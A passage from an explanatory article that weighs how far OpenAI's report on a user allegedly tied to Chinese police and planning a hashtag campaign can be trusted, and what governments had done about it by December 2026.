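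The hashtag is persuasive evidence largely because, according to OpenAI, the user proposed the campaign before the first matching posts appeared. Public posts can't confirm that order, because only OpenAI has the records of what the user typed and when. OpenAI also has the only records that prove the user's link to law enforcement, the claim a Chinese critic would have most reason to dispute.

OpenAI is unlikely to have made up the chats, since any employee with access to the records could expose the fraud, and the damage would far outweigh the benefit of one good story. Exaggeration is a more realistic worry, so OpenAI's commercial interests are a better reason to doubt its broad conclusions about Chinese strategy than to doubt a screenshot or an account's creation date. The company could reduce the remaining doubt by letting outside researchers read the chats in confidence and report whether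 its summary was fair.

### Policy consequences by late 2026

By early December 2026, no government appeared to have charged or sanctioned anyone over the conduct the user described, and none had publicly confirmed that the user was linked to the Chinese police.

The US Senate's bill on transnational repression was still pending. In February, Japan's LDP approved a foreign-agent register, but parliament would have to pass a law before anyone had to register.

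OpenAI chose not to name the user, which also made it hard for governments to respond directly. The February case study contains nothing that would let them freeze a bank account or refuse a visa. American or Japanese investigators could ask OpenAI for the details it didn't publish, but the company hasn't said whether it has shared them with any government.
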